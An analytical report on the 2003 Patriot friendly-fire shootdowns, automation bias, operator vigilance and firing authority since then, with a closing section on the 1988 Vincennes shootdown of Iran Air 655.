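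The Defense Science Board says that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, gave the Los Angeles Times a similar explanation and thought the pilot had done the right thing. Pilots were already nervous about Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which describes aircrews dropping chaff, maneuvering hard and calling radar planes for help when a Patriot locked on to them.

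If the official account is right, the F-16 pilot made much the same mistake as the crew that shot down the Tornado. Both thought they were under attack, mistook friendly forces for the enemy, and fired in self-defense. Automation does not explain the pilot's error, though it may have helped create the situation.

### The F/A-18

For weeks, the battalion involved in the second shootdown had been seeing missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs, an embedded television reporter, lived with its crews in Kuwait before the invasion and described the experience in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Once, soldiers were looking at an apparent ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

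A Patriot battery in Jordan had also reported false missile tracks before the war. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer told the battalion that it was impossible to reproduce the false tracks for training, so crews had to learn to recognize them on the job.

Just after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives U.S. Central Command's version of what followed. One Patriot battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control center, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected a missile too and concluded that the battery itself was the target. With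 each report, the operators at all three places became more confident that they were seeing a missile.

According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on the second battery's screen did not look like any earlier false track. It came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery itself. Intelligence officers had warned the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the area.

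According to Hawley, the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with their launchers in standby, when the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the system fired. Two interceptors hit one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that they were PAC-3s, a new type designed to strike the target directly. The crews celebrated at first because their screens showed that they had destroyed a missile.

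The other jet's label changed from "unknown" to ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Riggs's sources said that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire, so the jet survived. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down White's jet showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. These details come from unnamed soldiers, so they are less certain than the official findings.

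### Did a person or the computer fire at the F/A-18?

Central Command reported that the battalion's control center ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and Riggs both describe an order to ready the launchers, followed by an automatic launch. The accounts may differ partly in wording. Hawley says the order to ready the launchers amounted to an order to engage, so a short public summary could reasonably have called it one.

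The version in which the Patriot fired automatically has better support. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case, and Riggs got the same sequence of events from other sources more than a decade before Hawley published it.

Other writers treat the F/A-18 shootdown as a human decision. Scharre writes that humans were "in the loop" in both shootdowns, and the research organization CNA (2018) lists the F/A-18 as an example of fallible human judgment. "On the loop" would be more accurate, since the computer could fire on its own once a launcher was ready. CNA still has a point, because people at three posts had looked at the track and believed it was real before anyone gave the order.

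The Patriot crew also had a chance to stop the interceptors after launch. White's family sued Raytheon, and federal judge Richard Stearns's 2008 opinion, *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, describes the company's defense. Citing a Navy letter from August 2003, Raytheon argued that the tactical director had apparently not checked the detailed data on the track, and that nobody had given a hold-fire order, which would have destroyed the missiles in flight. An American radar plane was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly at the time, but Patriot was not connected to it.

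Raytheon had an interest in blaming the Army, although the Navy, which had lost the pilot, had less reason to shield either the company or the Army. No court tested the argument. Stearns dismissed the case because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets.

### A false track or a wrong label

The sources also disagree about what the error was. Central Command described operators mistaking a real jet for a missile. Hawley describes a false track, caused by electromagnetic interference, where there was no object. The interceptors flew toward the nonexistent missile, and the PAC-3's own seeker then found White's jet nearby. The Army's investigators also blamed an "electromagnetic anomaly", according to Stearns.

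In MIT Technology Review, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had challenged the Army's claims about Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, suggested a cause of such tracks. Many batteries stood close together, and one may have picked up another's radar signals. The computers might then have linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft nearby.

A radar works out distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

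distance = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. If a radar mistakes another battery's pulse for its own echo, the delay is meaningless and so is the distance. An error of 100 microseconds puts the object 15 km from its true position. If the two radars' timing also drifts apart by 10 microseconds every second, the false object appears to move at 1,500 m/s, about as fast as a ballistic missile. These numbers are only an illustration, and real radars have ways to reject stray signals, but they show how a small timing error could imitate a very fast object.

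Postol also argued that the interceptors' homing was faulty, because in two cases they made large course changes to reach jets that were not where the supposed missiles were. This fits Hawley's account well for the F/A-18 but is less convincing for the Tornado. The RAF board had data from the Tornado's recorder and found that the jet's real flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so no false target is needed to explain that shot.

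Whether the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 could have caught the error depends partly on whether the system mislabeled a real jet or interference created a false track. Riggs reports that pressing one tab would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. That would have revealed a mislabeled jet. If the crew was looking at a false track with a missile's speed, the speed reading might only have made them more confident. Alpha Battery's officers held fire after looking more closely, which suggests that the data could help at least some of the time.

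The dispute will probably never be settled from the electronic record, because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to Riggs.

### What the inquiries concluded

| Source | Causes it stressed | View of the crews |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board, as summarized by the Ministry of Defence | Eight contributing factors, including criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation and IFF | Followed the rules of engagement |
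| Central Command on the Tornado | Failure of the jet's IFF | No negligence |
| Central Command on the F/A-18 | Three posts reinforcing one another's mistake | Broke standard launch procedures, but no discipline |
| Army board, as described by Hawley | Training based on "rote drills" | Too little training for so lethal a system |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, no shared picture of the air, too much automation for the conditions | Trained to trust the software |
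| Hawley | Automation introduced without regard for the people supervising it | Did what the Army had trained them to do |
| Postol, in MIT Technology Review | Interference between radars and faulty homing | Misled by false targets |

Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the British jet's equipment, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board cited the equipment too, but it also criticized the American software, rules and training. The two sets of investigators shared information, so their findings probably differ because they chose to publish different causes.

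NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 incident, but Central Command's public summary did not specify which ones. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided that no discipline was warranted.

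### Two in 41,000 or two in 11

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, by the Defense Science Board's count. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. Both rates are correct, but the first is per sortie flown and the second is per Patriot engagement.

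The first figure is roughly a pilot's risk per flight, averaged over the whole war. The second concerns the shots that crews actually took. It is so much higher because the sky held thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The share of engagements that hit friends is

Fp / (Fp + Md)

where F is the number of friendly sorties, p is the chance that a sortie ends in a mistaken shootdown, M is the number of enemy missiles and d is the chance that a battery engages each one. With 41,000 sorties, a 1 in 20,500 chance of error and nine missiles that were all engaged, this gives 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 percent.

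If Iraq had fired 90 such missiles and nothing else had changed, friendly aircraft would have made up about 2 percent of Patriot's targets, even though the danger to each pilot would have been the same. With only nine missiles, reaching 1 percent would have required an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties, roughly 22 times lower than the actual rate. When enemy targets are rare, a system can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and friendly aircraft can still make up a large share of those it fires at.

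The per-sortie figure does not account for how many flights came near a Patriot battery. Sorties that never entered Patriot's coverage were in no danger from it, but including them lowers the average risk. Nobody seems to have published the number of sorties that did enter coverage, so the table shows the risk under different assumptions about that number.

| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
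|---|---|---|
| All sorties | 2 / 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sorties in Patriot coverage, if half of all sorties entered it | 2 / 20,500 | 1 in 10,250 |
| Sorties in Patriot coverage, if a tenth entered it | 2 / 4,100 | 1 in 2,050 |
| Meetings between one aircraft and one battery, if every sortie met all 60 batteries | 2 / 2,460,000 | 1 in 1.23 million |
| American engagements | 2 / 11 | 18% |

The fourth row reflects the Defense Science Board's remark that Patriot could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The coalition had about 60 batteries, up to 40 of them American. No aircraft came near all of them on an ordinary flight, so the true number of encounters was probably much lower than 2.46 million, unless one counts repeated observations of the same aircraft.

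All these rates are rough because there were only two shootdowns. If each sortie carried the same independent risk, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate per sortie is about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The same calculation for the engagements gives 2 to 52 percent. The count of 11 may also miss some firings, since an appendix to the Defense Science Board's report lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", though some of those volleys may have been second shots at the same missile.

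The 18 percent figure also understates how often the software was wrong when it displayed a missile. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 96 percent of the missile symbols were false. Crews evidently ignored most of these or kept their launchers from firing at them, so the number of shootdowns reflects many successful human checks as well as two failures.

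### What Patriot stopped

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful, based on evidence from other sensors, and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused deaths or damage. This is much stronger evidence than the Army had for its claims in 1991, though the missiles were slower than many ballistic missiles and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had.

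The benefit was large. On March 20, a battery shot down a missile over Kuwait. Riggs reports that Army commanders credited the battery with protecting a camp of 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. The Dhahran attack in 1991 had shown that a single missile could kill many soldiers. If the only alternative had been no defense, many commanders would have accepted a small risk to their own aircraft.

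The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado under the self-defense criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and tighter criteria would not have weakened the defense against ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because making crews wait long enough to check every ballistic missile track might have let a real missile through.

### Weighing the explanations

Working IFF would almost certainly have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved the F/A-18. Raytheon suggested that White's IFF may have been off, but if the computer was following a false track, it might not have matched a valid reply from the jet to that track. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, an IFF mode, had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Better transponders would make these shootdowns rarer, but a battery would still fire at an aircraft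 if its transponder failed and its flight path resembled a missile's.

Isolation mattered in both cases, but better communication links are not enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 was in contact with its battalion, and the reports they exchanged made everyone more certain of the same mistake. If two batteries each mislabel one jet in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same jet only one time in a million. But if shared software or interference causes the errors, the second report adds almost no information. A link to the radar plane would have helped far more, because its crew used a different system and had identified the jet correctly.

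The scale of the deployment made mistakes more likely. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. More batteries meant more possible interference and more chances to detect each friendly jet. But the Tornado would have met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile even with a single battery.

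Training contributed to both shootdowns. The crews had learned to act on the computer's label, and Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Alpha Battery's refusal to fire suggests that soldiers in the same battalion could do better, although Alpha was farther away and had more time. The battery that held fire the day after killing White had learned to distrust the computer from experience rather than training.

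In both shootdowns, the software presented an aircraft as a missile. Without that error, the crews would have had no reason to fire and the automatic mode would have had no target. The software was usually right about aircraft, though, and an occasional wrong label need not be fatal if someone checks it against other information. The errors led to deaths because the Army let crews and the automatic mode treat the label as almost enough reason to fire, at a time when almost everything in the air was friendly.

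People still disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the shootdowns. Scharre sees them as inevitable accidents of a complex system, and takes their different causes as a sign that more such failures were likely. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that this approach overlooks how militaries buy and develop their software. The history of Patriot favors the second view. Tests had shown misclassification before the war, and crews in Jordan and Kuwait had reported false missile detections weeks before one such detection led to White's death, though nobody could have foreseen the exact chain of events near Karbala.

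## What supervising operators can catch, and what the Army changed after 2003

To stop a mistaken shot, a supervisor with a veto has to be watching, doubt what the computer shows, have a way to check it, and still have time to act. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a supervisor met each condition 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the veto would stop only 41 percent of mistaken shots (0.8⁴). A crew that is fairly good at everything could therefore still let most errors through.

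### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 with a test that imitated the job. Volunteers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, reports that the volunteers' accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then more slowly. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored it. Noyes reports that feedback and shorter watches also helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

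Later researchers have found the same decline many times, though its size and speed depend on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 percent in half an hour, and *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the decline can begin within five minutes. A 2026 paper, *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, counts it among the most robust findings in attention research.

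Psychologists still disagree about the cause. A supervisor who misses more errors late in a watch may have become worse at recognizing them, or just more reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real errors that the supervisor reports, F is the share of normal events reported by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The figures below are invented.

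| State of the supervisor | Errors reported (H) | False alarms (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| More reluctant to object | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Less able to recognize errors | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

Hemmerich and colleagues reviewed recent studies in which growing reluctance and brief lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than lost sensitivity did. If that holds for air defense, a crew's willingness to object matters a great deal, and commanders can influence it. Before 2003, the Army weakened that willingness by teaching Patriot crews to trust the system without question.

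Patriot crews face an extreme version of Mackworth's task. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defense center after the invasion of Iraq, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes.

An experiment reported by MIT News came closer to this workload. Participants spent four hours supervising four simulated drones, which needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted almost half the time. Low workload did not always hurt performance, though, and some participants did well despite being distracted for nearly a third of the time. That result is less reassuring for air defense, where a few seconds of inattention that would not harm a drone search could let a mistaken launch go ahead.

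### When the computer has already given an answer

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) tested how readily people accept a machine's advice when they identify aircraft.

The experimenters recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten test rounds. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or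 still in training.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they deferred. The advice was right about half the time, so it contradicted participants in about half the rounds, whatever their skill. If nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people deferred in roughly 46 percent of disagreements.

The chance of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. A stronger background seemed to help people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

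The study measures reliance more than bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice. They were also members of the general public, whereas soldiers train for the job, can question their equipment and know that people may die. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice on the ground that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in real life, but the experiment doesn't show how often a trained crew would accept a wrong label. It does suggest that a little familiarity with a machine can be worse than none. That is worrying because the training that the Army's own inquiry criticized as "rote drills" may have given crews similarly limited familiarity.

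### Losing the picture

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Someone who controls each step develops this awareness along the way, while a supervisor may have to develop it after something has gone wrong. Hawley writes that there is considerable evidence that supervisors notice problems later and take longer to regain control, but he gives no figures.

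In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they could have saved. The pilots were highly trained and had more than four minutes to work out the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a flurry of alerts made it overwhelmingly hard for them to recognize what was happening. It also describes a concern that heavy automation had eroded pilots' skills.

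Patriot crews have less time than that. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Even a minute is little time to compare a track with flight plans and reports from other units.

### Hawley's "dangerous middle ground"

After more than 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The military can say that a human is in control because someone sits at the console, but the computer in effect makes the decision. This also applies to semi-automatic mode, because an operator who always accepts the recommendation adds only a short delay.

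Hawley places Patriot in what the design writer Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. Operators still have to intervene in unusual situations, but the system does so much of the work that they lose the attention and practice they need to intervene.

More automation can still make a system safer, even if its supervisors become less vigilant. Suppose a system mislabels 100 tracks in 10,000 and its supervisors catch 80 percent of the errors, which leaves 20. If engineers cut the errors to one in 10,000 and the supervisors become so complacent that they catch none, one remains. But if commanders respond to the improvement by using the system on 20 times as many tracks, 20 errors will again get through.

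Hawley's main remedy is training in which crews practice on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. Yet Hawley also calls it unreasonable in many respects to expect crews to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean. On that view, good training improves supervision, but supervision remains a weak safeguard. The battery that held its fire in April 2003 shows that it still has some value.

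Distrusting the automation can also be dangerous. Montgomery points out that crews learn in peacetime to trust human judgment over the machine, but in war may have to trust the machine to survive. Hawley partly agrees, and accepts that a large missile raid can overwhelm operators who won't let the automation work. Crews therefore have to be suspicious of the computer most of the time, but recognize when distrusting it is more dangerous than trusting it.

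### Why the Army and Navy used similar automation differently

CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis emphasizes the organization more than the individual operator. The two systems have similar automatic functions, but Kahn and colleagues found that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track, which they could do by hand even when the automatic functions were on.

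Kahn and colleagues also cite a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty. They read the warning as a sign of the Navy's greater skepticism. But the same passage tells crews who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact is an enemy, even though faulty equipment could explain the lack of a correct reply.

Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis can't establish how much the organizations mattered, because the crowded skies of 2003 would have tested any service's procedures. The Navy's approach also didn't prevent the crew of USS Vincennes from misreading correct Aegis data in 1988. But organizations can choose their staffing. A Patriot control station had two operators, compared with ten or twelve people on an Aegis watch, so fewer people could notice that something was wrong.

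*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so officials should examine these design choices before they award a contract. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon's purchasing process leaves serious testing with operators until it is too late to change the design. Patriot's history after 2003 partly supports both arguments. Permission to fire changed quickly, but the software took years to change, and the Army hardly changed how it trained and assigned its soldiers.

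### The Air Force takes back permission to fire

According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 shootdown the Air Force withdrew all authority for Patriot units to fire on their own, even in self-defense. From then on, Air Force controllers had to authorize each engagement. The order may not have reached every unit immediately, since soldiers told the reporter Robert Riggs that one battery still had authority to fire the next day.

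This protected friendly aircraft but largely removed the defense against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can ask permission to fire. The decision did no harm because no more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, which Hawley attributes to luck. The episode is good evidence that commanders can quickly revoke a weapon's authority to fire, but weaker evidence that they would do so while missiles were still landing on their own troops.

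Who made the decision also mattered, because the Air Force's own pilots were flying in front of the batteries. The standby order after the first shootdown had been a much milder precaution.

In January 2017, nearly 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that similar limits were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority over every Patriot shot.

Doctrine doesn't require commanders to keep such tight control. U.S. Air Force doctrine lets the area air defense commander delegate authority to regional or sector commanders, and says authority should go to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and other orders allow. Air University's *No Base Is Safe* adds that doctrine still doesn't settle who exercises authority over units protecting individual bases. A commander could therefore order wider authority for batteries again without any public change of policy.

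### Repairing the crew as well as the computer

In 2004, General Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley reported in 2007 that the team had studied the cases, watched crews train, and recommended that soldiers, not the computer, make the final decision to fire and that the Army develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board called for similar changes, including training on confusing scenarios with surprises. The Pentagon's testing office, in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2005), wanted more simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets along with friendly aircraft, and wanted to test Patriot in joint exercises with many types of aircraft.

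The Army responded with new software and a new control center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the room from which officers direct an Aegis cruiser in combat. It had in effect accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement safely. If the new center worked, its larger team would take over the decision to fire.

A 2006 test of the new arrangement was the closest thing to an experiment on situation awareness in Patriot crews, and its results were poor. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, gives no count but reports that simulated friendly-fire kills were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that led to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links. The crews had missed their performance targets in training, so the results don't show whether a well-prepared team in the new center would have done better.

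The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more operator training than the existing standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored this finding and described the system as sound. The Army had often treated such problems as training issues to fix later, then never fixed them.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, which Hawley thought was its most important change. More people oversaw each decision to fire, and trainees practiced handling incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's labels. But the courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still left their posts before they were fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

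Hawley is not a neutral judge of this effort, having warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Hawley recalls a member of the later investigation saying that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the Army's evaluators also found the training inadequate.

### Al Udeid and the war with Iran

On June 23, 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Altman (2025) reported in *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* that the defense included the largest volley of Patriot interceptors American forces had ever launched. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had about two minutes to react. The Patriot battalion in the region had moved there from the Indo-Pacific earlier that year, according to TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By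 A Quarter*.

Patriot shot down 13 missiles and let another fall harmlessly off target, Australian Defence Magazine reports. If one officer had approved those 13 engagements one by one, he or she would have had about nine seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that a track is falling along a ballistic arc, but hardly enough to check it against anything else. The crews could instead have shared the work, approved several targets together or used automatic mode, and public accounts don't show which they did. The attack also didn't test identification very hard, because Qatar had closed its airspace beforehand.

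Patriot crews saw far more combat in the 2026 war. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that the Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East destroyed more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. That total includes 125 missiles from the 2025 fighting and targets destroyed by systems other than Patriot.

David Shank, a retired colonel who once commanded a Patriot battalion, told TWZ during the war that a human decision-maker ultimately directs a lower-level unit to engage a specific target (*Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*). He was describing how investigators would generally examine a failed interception, not what any particular crew did. His description is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 statement that the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode.

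That statement is hard to reconcile with the Army's experience in 1991, when semi-automatic operation seemed too slow for ballistic missiles. Earlier warning from distant sensors may since have made human approval workable. Or the statement may be too broad, and crews may still be able to use the automatic mode in a heavy raid. The orders that would settle this are not public.

Frequent attacks may also help crews stay vigilant. Noel Del Real, the senior warrant officer of the Army's Middle East air defense command, told Aviation Week that soldiers enter a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode" once they accept that they are the enemy's first target. That is plausible, because over 1,200 targets in 14 months is nearly three a day on average. But an alert crew that expects attacks may also be quicker to believe that a missile symbol is real, and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 was expecting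 heavy attacks.

Shortages now give commanders another reason to control each shot, because a mistaken or unnecessary launch uses up an interceptor that a base may need the next day. Aviation Week reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in late July 2026 that the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen from 2,330 before the war to between 759 and 827. Shank told TWZ that crews let a missile land if it is heading for empty desert.

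### One network for many radars

The Army is replacing Patriot's separate command equipment with IBCS (Integrated Battle Command System), a network that connects different radars, command posts and interceptors. It can also take data from Aegis ships and F-35 fighters. IBCS is in service in Poland and in full-rate production in the United States, according to Kenn Todorov of Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer.

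Todorov told Australian Defence Magazine that Patriot used about 50 interceptors against the 13 missiles at Al Udeid, or nearly four for each. In the company's simulation of the same attack with IBCS, the ratio was "much closer to one to one". Better coordination could plausibly stop several batteries from firing at the same missile, but Todorov was promoting the product and gave no exact figure.

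The network could also supply the link to radar planes that Patriot lacked in 2003, so an officer could see when two sensors gave conflicting data about a track. That would help only if the software displayed the conflict instead of resolving it without alerting the officer. Connected posts could still reinforce one another's mistakes, as they did before the F/A-18 shootdown.

Shank told TWZ that if a battery's radar breaks down or is destroyed, another battery's radar can stand in for it. The launchers remain usable, but the crew firing them then depends on a track that its own radar can't confirm. Todorov's public claims for IBCS cover sensors and interceptor numbers, but not who approves a shot or whether the network has an automatic firing mode.

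### How long the authority stayed withdrawn

| Period | Who could permit a Patriot shot | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second shootdown in 2003 | Batteries, in self-defense and against ballistic missiles | In use against ballistic missiles |
| Rest of the 2003 war | The Air Force | No further launches |
| January 2017 | The Air Force | Not public |
| Al Udeid, June 2025 | Not public | Not public |
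| 2026 | A higher-level decision-maker, by Shank's account | No longer used, according to the Congressional Research Service |

The Air Force took back the batteries' independent authority to fire within days of the second shootdown and kept it for at least 13 years and nine months. The Army also stopped using the automatic mode, though the date is not public. Militaries can therefore reverse this kind of delegation, and the reversal can last. But Patriot had been in service for 19 years by the second shootdown, and earlier warnings from tests and close calls had not been enough to prompt these changes. The automatic mode also remains in the software, so a commander who wanted it back would not need engineers to rebuild it.

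## Mistaken shootdowns in which a person made the decision

People also shoot down the wrong aircraft when they approve each shot. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The accidents with automated guns and missiles described so far killed far fewer people in total.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

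Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings are in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Analysts reconstructed the Aegis data from the ship's tapes and compared it with what the crew remembered.

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. Since the attack on USS Stark the year before, captains had also received clearer orders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

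| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude and speed recorded | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 | Just after takeoff | A sailor labels the track "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 knots | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 6:51 | 28 | About 7,000 ft, 350 knots | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles, and an officer suggests it may be an airliner |
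| 6:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft, 360 knots | The captain holds fire |
| 6:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Soon afterward, a sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft, 385 knots | The ship fires two missiles |

The recorded data show an ordinary airliner that climbed the whole way, sent a civilian IFF code, and stayed within its air corridor, about 3 miles from the centerline.

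The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 because of a single IFF reading. The operator's console accepted replies only from a limited area, called a gate, which did not follow the selected aircraft. The operator selected the airliner at takeoff and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. The console showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator attached it to the airliner.

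The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last half minute, the sailor who coordinated tactical information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others later supported this. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to read it from a smaller display. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, found that the captain's air defense adviser could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of an attack unconsciously make new information fit that belief.

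Cox (2018), a Navy historian, gives another explanation in *H-020-1*. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending toward its carrier far away. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty does not give this as a cause, but the investigation's timeline offers some support, because it shows an operator looking up track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that track was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, much faster than the airliner ever flew. If Cox is right, "the computer was correct" is too generous, because reusing a track number in the middle of a battle invites this mistake.

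### Who fired the missiles

Shooting down Flight 655 took several human decisions, although people sometimes say that Aegis did it by itself. Rogers told the regional task force that he planned to fire, and its commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Rogers then turned the firing key. The missile operator asked for spoken confirmation of the order, received it, and pressed a button marked "firing authorize".

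The public copy of the investigation omits the section on doctrine statements, so it does not show which automatic functions were on. But the operator's button press rules out auto-special for this shot, since auto-special needs no such action. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis. But Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

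Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report mattered much. He thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat anyway, because it was flying toward the ship from a military airfield during a battle and was not answering warnings. But Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

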